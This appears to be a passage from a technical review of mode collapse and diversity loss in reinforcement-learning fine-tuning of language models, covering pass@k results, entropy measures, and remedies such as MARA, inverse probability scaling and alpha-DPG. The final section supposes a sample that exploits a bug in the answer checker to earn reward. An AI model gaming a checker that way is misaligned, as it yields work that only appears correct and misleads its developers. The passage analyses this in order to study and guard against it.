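Accuracy (pass@1) can rise while pass@k at large k falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%.

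However, pass@k misses one kind of collapse completely. A model that always writes the same correct derivation scores 100% at every k.

### Lost errors and lost strategies

Yu and colleagues counted solution strategies as well as solved problems. They took the completions that reach a correct answer by valid reasoning and split their entropy into the part that comes from the choice of strategy and the part that comes from differences between completions using the same strategy. A model's entropy can therefore fall without the model losing any correct strategy, either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it writes up each strategy in a more standard way.

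According to Yu and colleagues, correct-solution mode collapse occurs when training concentrates a model's valid solutions on a substantially smaller effective number of strategies. They call the collapse harmful only if pass@k at large k, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, also falls.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models for one epoch on 8,000 problems, using six RLVR methods, and compared the models' strategies on a fixed set of 200 prompts before and after training. A judge model assessed the reasoning, and people checked its verdicts and the grouping into strategies. The table shows results for three of the methods, with accuracy and pass@64 measured on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. EP-GRPO and GTPO are variants of GRPO that take entropy into account.

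| Model | Effective strategies retained | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 100% | 48.6% | 92.8% |
| 3B, GRPO | 94.2% | 63.8% | 93.0% |
| 3B, EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 61.4% | 93.2% |
| 3B, GTPO | 83.7% | 61.0% | 85.6% |
| 7B base | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| 7B, GRPO | 89.6% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| 7B, EP-GRPO | 96.2% | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| 7B, GTPO | 85.9% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The models trained with GTPO lost the most strategies at both sizes, and their pass@64 fell by 7.2 and 5.2 points, so GTPO is the clearest case of harmful narrowing. The 3B model trained with GRPO also lost some strategies, but its pass@64 did not fall. The same was true of four of the six methods at that size.

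Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Yu and colleagues call the link exploratory because the correlations cover only six and five methods, respectively, with one run each. None of the models came close to using a single strategy, and even the worst kept 84% of the base model's effective number of strategies.

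### One attempt and 256 attempts

Longer training can reduce diversity further. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 maths problems, without a KL penalty, and then drew 256 samples per test problem.

| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO |
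|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The final gap on AIME 2025, a hard American school competition, is only two of the 30 problems. The losses were larger on two other benchmarks. With REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, pass@256 fell from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and from 80.9% to 72.4% on MinervaMath.

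Much of the drop in pass@256 came in the later epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@256 on those two benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while average accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues had already found this reversal in several model families and in maths, coding and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its tuned version by about nine points when each had 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't give it new ones.

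Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since maths checkers test only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the grade-school problems that each model got right in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the base model's lead on the grade-school problems.

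The sampling settings are a bigger concern. All three groups that drew these pass@k curves (Yue's, Chen's and Zhou's) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p set to 0.95. Suppose the base model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.6, the second token's probability drops to 9%, and top-p keeps it. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the temperature reduces the second token to 2.5% and top-p removes it, so a token that has only lost half its probability never appears in the samples. Tuned models may therefore still be able to solve some of the problems they seem to have lost, if they are sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation.

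### Questions gained and lost

A fall in pass@k can hide newly solved questions because it is a net result. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared tuned models with their starting models question by question. They counted a question as solved if at least one sample was correct. They drew 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question for most models, depending on the benchmark, and 256 for OLMo.

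| Tuned model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of the gaps could be due to chance. Two equally capable models would still differ on some questions by chance, with gains and losses about equally likely. A gap as large as Phi-4's would then arise about a third of the time, and one as large as OLMo's about one time in seven. The gaps for ProRL and Skywork are far too large to be explained by chance.

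Most questions remained solvable with enough attempts, and some became much easier. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's accuracy was 96% in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%.

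### Can RLVR widen coverage?

ProRL's developers argued that prolonged training can substantially extend a model's reasoning in fields where the base model is weak. Wu and colleagues' counts partly support this claim. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside maths, and on three puzzle tasks the earlier version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of samples tested. But ProRL-1.5B-v2 also lost 113 questions outside maths, almost three times as many as it gained there.

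Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary RLVR solves some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these gains will be luck, since a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing all 256. Their stronger evidence comes from updating the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

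GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every sampled answer is wrong, so Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. The updates then made those answers less likely.

They argue that most ordinary updates can't improve pass@256. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already nearly 100%, and further training only concentrates the policy. But one success in eight attempts doesn't prove that the success rate is that high. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 72%.

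The full method gives more weight to problems that are likely to improve pass@k. On MinervaMath, it raised accuracy from 24.4% to 37.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 80.9% to 81.1%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Except on AIME, the method mainly prevented losses in pass@k.

Zhou takes nearly the opposite approach to the unsolved problems, replacing the reward update with a KL penalty for any problem that none of eight samples from the base model solves. A solution with a 1% probability is absent from 92% of groups of eight, so the reward rarely reinforces it, while updates on other problems keep changing the parameters it depends on. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this method had higher accuracy and coverage than ordinary GRPO.

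Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for this interference between problems directly. For a small update on one completion, the log-probability of a solution to another problem changes by approximately

learning rate × advantage × dot product of the two completions' log-probability gradients.

If the dot product is negative, making the first completion more likely makes the other solution less likely. Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct solutions written by the base model and found that training increasingly lowered their probability. Pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps, while accuracy kept rising. A change in the model's style could also lower the probability of particular texts, but across the checkpoints they compared, stronger interference went with larger falls in pass@128.

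*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also starts from the difficulty that standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce on a problem with no correct sample. It argues that presenting training problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can extend what a model can solve.

These results are consistent with the claim that the usual RLVR recipe loses more rare solutions than it finds, but they count against the broader claim that RLVR can never add to a model's coverage. They come from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger ones.

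### Varied tokens and fixed answers

A model's token-level entropy can rise while its final answers become more alike. Wu and colleagues drew 32 samples per question on maths benchmarks and measured the entropy of both the tokens and the final answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average entropy per token | Entropy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL's starting model | 54.5% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| ProRL | 65.4% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
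| DAPO-32B's starting model | 43.0% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| DAPO-32B | 61.3% | 0.29 | 0.61 |

This is possible because the entropy of a whole completion equals the entropy of its final answer plus the average entropy of the ways to reach that answer. A model that gives two answers equally often, with one fixed derivation for each, has a total entropy of 0.69 nats. If training leaves it with one answer but 1,000 equally likely derivations, the total rises to 6.9 nats while the entropy of the answer falls to zero. If the completions stay the same length, the average entropy per token also rises tenfold.

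A commenter on the blog post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared a model whose varied text always reaches the same outcome to a chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent, who may have many equally good moves that all lead to victory. The stories that always ended in a wedding could likewise have been unpredictable from one word to the next.

The answer entropy in the table counts wrong and unfinished answers, so on problems with one correct answer it should fall as accuracy rises. Its fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models lost useful diversity. Low token entropy doesn't prove such a loss either. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, GTPO drove entropy per token close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the final models still had about 85% of the base model's effective number of strategies.

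### Chat models and the number 97

Comparisons are less consistent for chat and creative writing. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models, while the instruction-following model described earlier kept 99% of its base model's diversity. Many other examples have no base model for comparison. For example, researchers sampled 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in 2023, and more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. This is strong evidence of repetition, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

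The best-known example of sameness in a chat model's answers comes from text-davinci-002, which many people wrongly believed OpenAI had trained with RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a writer known as Janus asked OpenAI's models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model, text-davinci-002, put much more probability on 97 than on any other number. With other wordings of the request, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%.

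When Janus made the prompt look like a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 gave a much flatter distribution over the numbers, which showed that it could still produce the others.

Janus also blamed RLHF at first but later corrected the post, because OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on examples written by people and on model outputs that had received the highest rating. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models.

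Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make a model's answers more alike, but this comparison doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. It used only four prompts, all asking for random numbers, and one commenter found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry. The highly rated outputs also came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate them.

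Human ratings are another possible cause. Raters may prefer text that feels familiar, or verse that rhymes because it is easier to judge. If raters' scores equal quality plus α times the log-probability of the text under the reference model, the tilted distribution raises the reference odds between two completions of equal quality to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, odds of 3 to 2 become about 86 to 1. The reward would cause this concentration even if the optimiser worked perfectly and people wanted both completions equally.

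### Isolating the reward's contribution

Wu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same dataset. On Minerva, DAPO was more accurate with one attempt per problem, at 40.8% compared with 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and DAPO 55.2%.

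The supervised model's extra coverage could have come from the written solutions it was trained on, so this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The DAPO model learned only from its own attempts and their scores. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning through distillation, which trains it on a stronger model's solutions.

A better experiment would train several copies of one starting model on the same prompts. One copy would receive the real reward. A second would have its rewards shuffled among the completions in each group, which keeps their average and spread but removes any connection with the text. If both copies' outputs narrowed equally after the same number of updates, the information in the reward couldn't be the cause.

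A third copy would receive a reward of 1 for every acceptable completion and 0 for the rest. If it kept more alternatives than the first copy at the same rate of acceptable answers, this would suggest that score differences between acceptable completions caused the first copy's additional loss of variety. A fourth copy would be trained by supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own acceptable completions, so it would see no new solutions. Its target is the filtered reference, so comparing it with the third copy would show how much variety the reinforcement learning updates remove even when all acceptable completions earn the same reward. Each version would need several runs, because chance can determine which of two equally rewarded answers becomes dominant.

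## Which changes to the reward keep the alternatives alive?

Giving every acceptable completion the same reward removes the incentive to prefer one of them, but it doesn't determine how the probability is divided among them. Some of the main remedies aim to keep the reference model's relative probabilities, others to give every acceptable completion an equal share, and others to make each completion's share proportional to its reward.

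*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise classifies training algorithms by their target distribution and the divergence they use to approach it. For ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1, it derives a target equal to the current policy restricted to correct outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If training has already made "Ash" rare relative to "Smoky", the next target keeps the same ratio, so the reward does not restore the share "Ash" has lost.

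### Equal shares for every good output

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, proposes Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which cancels the reference model's preferences among good outputs. The developer chooses a threshold τ above which an output counts as good. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Sample a batch of completions from the policy and score them.
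2. Among those that score at least τ, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every completion y that scores at least τ with r(z) + β[log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.
4. Update the policy as usual, with a KL penalty of the same β.

To find the optimum, put the new reward into the tilted distribution. The weight of a good completion is

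π₀(y) · exp(r(z)/β) · π₀(z)/π₀(y) = π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

The completion's reference probability has cancelled, so every good completion has the same weight. Clipping the rewards at τ would give the good completions equal rewards, but each weight would still contain π₀(y), so their relative odds would stay the same as under the reference model.

The change to the reward can be small. If the reference model gives "1" in 99 of every 100 correct replies and "2" in the remaining one, MARA adds β log 99 to the reward for "2". This addition is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and about 0.005 at β = 0.001. A smaller β requires a smaller addition because it magnifies the effect of every difference in reward.

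When MARA's reward is combined with the KL penalty, a good completion y receives r(z) − β log[π(y)/π₀(z)], which falls as the current policy makes y more common. MARA therefore acts like an entropy bonus that applies only to good completions.

In the 1-or-2 experiment, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed, but many of the MARA runs gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on open-ended chat. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for three epochs on 10,000 English prompts, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. They drew ten replies to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO, one of the baselines, subtracts the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt from each sample's reward.

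| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct replies out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

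The untrained model had the most variety of meaning, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the replies. The four trained models scored too close together to separate, with standard errors of about 0.009, so MARA showed no clear advantage on this measure. With the usual KL penalty, MARA's gain in distinct replies, from 3.88 to 4.14, is also uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 0.24. The evidence for a gain is stronger with the reversed KL, although the proof of equal shares doesn't cover that case.

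MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, which may not produce the variety a user wants. If 1,000 wordings of "Smoky" and 10 wordings of "Ash" pass the threshold, equal shares give "Smoky" 99% of the probability. Similarly, in a drug-design test with a model that writes molecules as text, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task, but the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59.

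Long texts are also a problem, because their log-probabilities can differ by hundreds. If the anchor has a log-probability of −100 and another accepted text has −500, the second text gets a bonus of 4 at β = 0.01. That is four times the reward for a correct answer, so the total reward no longer stays between 0 and 1.

### Shares in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each output's reward by how often the policy produces it. They call this inverse probability scaling. For a softmax policy under the ordinary gradient, the logit of output i moves at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J). Replacing rᵢ with rᵢ/pᵢ changes the average reward to

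Σ pₖ(rₖ/pₖ) = Σ rₖ = S,

so the logit now moves at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ/pᵢ − S) = rᵢ − pᵢS.

This is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ/S, so each output's probability is proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to this point if no reward is negative and at least one is positive. The derivation treats the probability in the denominator as a constant during each update. If that probability were allowed to vary, the objective would equal S for every policy and its gradient would be zero.

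The algorithm samples a group of completions and estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. It divides each completion's reward by the frequency of its outcome, or by a small floor ε if the frequency is lower, and then makes an ordinary GRPO update.

| | "Smoky" | "Ash" |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 6 | 2 |
| Frequency | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reward divided by frequency | 1.33 | 4.00 |
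| After subtracting the mean of 2 | −0.67 | 2.00 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | −0.58 | 1.73 |

Ordinary GRPO would give all eight samples an advantage of zero and leave the imbalance unchanged. If "Smoky" had a lead of 0.01, ordinary GRPO would make the imbalance worse, but inverse probability scaling would still favour "Ash" almost exactly as in the table. But inverse probability scaling can't help an alternative that is missing from the group.

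On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while inverse probability scaling found them all. The distance between the learned and target distributions fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions it fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. In the grid world where 35 paths led to one end point and 7 to the other, the policy trained with inverse probability scaling reached both end points about equally often, but it settled on only a few of the available paths to each.

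The language-model test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of them listed. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B with a reward of 1 for any valid answer, so the target was equal probability for every valid answer. They measured the percentage of valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples. FlowRL, a rival method, trains towards a distribution weighted by an exponential function of the reward.

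| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in direct measures of variety, averaged over five runs. The causal-graph result depends on the settings and is the best of 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor. All 15 beat GRPO's 16.0%, but groups of four reached only 17.6%. Larger groups estimate frequencies better but also allow much smaller frequencies, which can make the scaled rewards unstable. With groups of 32, recovery ranged from 26% to 35%.

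The puzzles suit the method because a program can check whether two answers are the same. In ordinary writing, almost every text is unique. If all eight texts in a group differ, each has a frequency of 1/8, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels that number, and the method becomes standard GRPO. To use the method for stories or cat names, a developer needs a reliable way to group texts by meaning during training.

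The target shares also depend on where the reward's zero point is set. With rewards of 1.00 for "Smoky", 0.99 for "Ash" and 0 for a refusal, the target shares are 50.3%, 49.7% and 0%. Adding 1 to every reward raises the share of refusals to 20.0% and lowers the other two to 40.1% and 39.9%. The same addition leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. Learned reward models usually have no meaningful zero and often give negative scores, so a developer would have to choose a zero point before setting target shares this way.

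### Keeping the reference model's odds

The filtered reference is a natural target when the reference model's preferences among correct answers are worth keeping. A small β brings the optimum close to it, but trained policies often collapse before reaching it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) therefore targets the filtered reference directly, using a different measure of distance.

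For this target p, the usual measure, KL(π‖p), is infinite, as explained earlier. The reversed measure, KL(p‖π), is finite and becomes large when the policy gives too little probability to outputs that are likely under the target. Kruszewski and colleagues' algorithm, α-DPG, uses the α-divergences, a family that runs from KL(p‖π) at α = 0 to KL(π‖p) at α = 1.

1. Sample completions from the current policy and check each one.
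2. Use these samples, reweighted by π₀/π, to estimate how often the reference model would be correct.
3. Divide the reference probability of each correct completion by that estimate to get its target probability p(y). Incorrect completions have p(y) = 0.
4. Give each completion a reward of [p(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10.
5. Subtract the average reward of the other samples and make a policy gradient update.

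In the cat-name example, the filtered reference gives "Smoky" 62.5% and "Ash" 37.5%. Suppose the policy has collapsed to 98% and 2%.

| | "Smoky" | "Ash" | A refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at α = 0.25 | −0.29 | 8.01 | −1 |
| Reward at α = 0.999 | −0.0004 | 0.003 | −1 |

At α = 0.25, the reward strongly favours the neglected name. At α = 0.999, the two names earn almost the same reward and only correctness matters, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The cap prevents a rare completion from dominating an update. Without it, training was unstable when α was about 0.5 or less.

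Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200, with 256 attempts at each. Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of the methods compared, and a pass@1 well above the starting model's. With α = 0.999, pass@1 was similar to GRPO's and pass@256 was generally higher. No method was best at every number of attempts.

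Lowering α to 0.25 preserved rare solutions but made the model less reliable. GRPO and α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy, but left others with no correct proof in 256 attempts. With the lower α, fewer problems became easy and only three became unsolved. Models whose proofs used a wider range of lemmas generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. On one problem the researchers examined, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. This evidence comes from one task and one starting model.

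Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on the usual KL divergence, under which a policy can leave out parts of the target with little penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues answer this common argument by pointing out that a flexible enough policy reaches the same target under the usual divergence or an alternative, and they conclude that the problem must be the target itself. Which explanation applies depends on whether the model can represent the target. In the 1-or-2 task it could, and changing the target helped. For long proofs it may not be able to, and the choice of divergence then determines which part of the target is lost. Favoring coverage can lower accuracy. In Dymetman's bigram model, the policy that best covered the filtered reference was correct only 39% of the time.

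The divergence could also matter by changing the path training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to separate these explanations. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would be part of the cause.

### Matching shares within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's objective and adds a distribution-matching term. Its method is called Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). An unrelated method with the same name, from *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025), aims at the tilted distribution.

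For each group of samples, DMPO calculates a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is now a temperature. It also calculates each sample's share under the policy from the exponential of its average log-probability per token. The extra loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares, multiplied by a weight λ. Samples with equal rewards have equal target shares, regardless of the reference odds.

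Li and colleagues state that a policy with zero matching loss would sample whole texts in proportion to exp(reward/α). This does not hold, because the loss uses log-probability averaged over tokens. Suppose two 400-token texts have rewards that differ by 0.1, with α = 1/15 as in the experiments. Zero loss requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 1.5, and so their total log-probabilities to differ by 600. The policy would then be e⁶⁰⁰ times as likely to produce the better text, which is a collapse. The loss is also insensitive to large imbalances between texts with equal rewards. If two such texts of 100 tokens differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, their shares within the group differ by only 10%, but one is 22,000 times as likely as the other.

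DMPO raised the average quality of solutions to optimisation puzzles, such as finding short routes, from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference solver's in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. It also raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%. Each training step took about 15% longer than with GRPO. Lowering the temperature α from 1/15 to 1/20 reduced the image result to 38.2%, slightly below GRPO's 38.4%.

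The evidence that DMPO preserves alternatives is weaker. With 16 attempts per puzzle, its solution quality was 58.3%, compared with 51.9% for GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more varied solutions, but they don't count distinct answers, and better individual solutions could produce the same result. Entropy was also lower under DMPO than under GRPO.

### A larger β or an earlier stop

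Raising β requires no new algorithm and keeps the reference odds between tied outputs, but it also leaves more probability on bad outputs. In the cat-name example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases refusals from almost none to 8.5%. Kruszewski and colleagues found that GRPO with β = 0.1 preserved rare proofs about as well as their method at α = 0.25, and again only three problems became unsolved. Their method still solved more problems at every number of attempts they plotted. Raising β is a reasonable first step, though no value in the 1-or-2 experiment reliably prevented collapse.

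Early stopping keeps whatever output probabilities the policy has when training ends, and it gives up any later gains in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from throughout their 1-or-2 runs. At the same level of correctness, the best MARA checkpoints produced more varied outputs than the best ordinary ones, so stopping the ordinary runs earlier would not have matched MARA. This evidence comes from one small task in which collapse was unusually easy to produce.

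The published gains are not a reliable way to rank the methods, because the experiments differ too much. For example, Sinha and colleagues report that inverse probability scaling raised the number of high-scoring molecules in a drug design task from 5,695 to 7,371. This is a much larger gain than MARA's on drug design, but the two groups scored molecules against different proteins, so they were effectively working on different problems.

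### What each target costs when the scorer is right or wrong

The table compares the targets using the four invented completions from the earlier clipping example. A, B, C and D have rewards of 10, 4, 3 and 0, and reference probabilities of 0.1%, 10%, 30% and 59.9%. A score of 3 or more counts as good, and β is 0.5 unless the table gives another value. The last two columns show the average true reward, first if A deserves its score of 10 and then if A is worthless.

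| Target | A | B | C | D | A deserves 10 | A is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 9.995 | 0.003 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 5 | 0.5% | 16.2% | 39.7% | 43.5% | 1.89 | 1.84 |
| Ceiling of 3 | 0.25% | 24.8% | 74.5% | 0.4% | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| Filtered reference | 0.25% | 24.9% | 74.8% | 0% | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| MARA | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.2% | 5.66 | 2.33 |
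| Reward proportions | 58.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 7.35 | 1.47 |

If the scores are accurate, the filtered reference performs poorly because it keeps the reference odds and so almost never produces A, the best completion. MARA and reward proportions do much better while keeping B and C common. If A's score is a mistake, the order reverses, because keeping the reference odds limits the damage from a wrongly scored output that the reference model rarely produces. Equal shares remove that protection.

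If a model produces outputs in proportion to their rewards, its average reward also depends on how many mediocre outputs exist. One output with a reward of 1 and a hundred with a reward of 0.1 have a total reward of 11, so the best output gets only 9% of the probability and the average reward is 0.18. MARA avoids this if its threshold is above 0.1, but it treats all outputs above the threshold as equally good.

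With rewards of 0 and 1, none of these targets requires giving up correctness, so the main risk is a checker that accepts bad answers. Suppose seven samples in a group solve a problem honestly and the eighth exploits a bug in the checker. All eight earn 1, so ordinary GRPO makes no update. Inverse probability scaling gives the exploit an advantage of 2.65 and each honest answer −0.38, because the exploit is rare. A frequency floor of 0.2 doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO rescales the rewards to the same values.

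MARA could be even more vulnerable on long texts. A maths checker that reads only the final answer accepts any nonsense that ends in the right number. Such texts vastly outnumber sensible solutions, so giving every accepted text equal probability would put nearly all the probability on nonsense. Training might never find most of it, but would reinforce whatever it did find. Under the filtered reference, nonsense that made up one in a million of the reference model's accepted answers would keep that share.

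Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward doesn't penalise them enough, and they recommend separate safeguards, such as toxicity filters for molecules. Kruszewski and colleagues' method follows the checker less strictly to gain variety. They are concerned that this might cause harm when the checker enforces a safety rule, even though an occasional failed proof does little harm.
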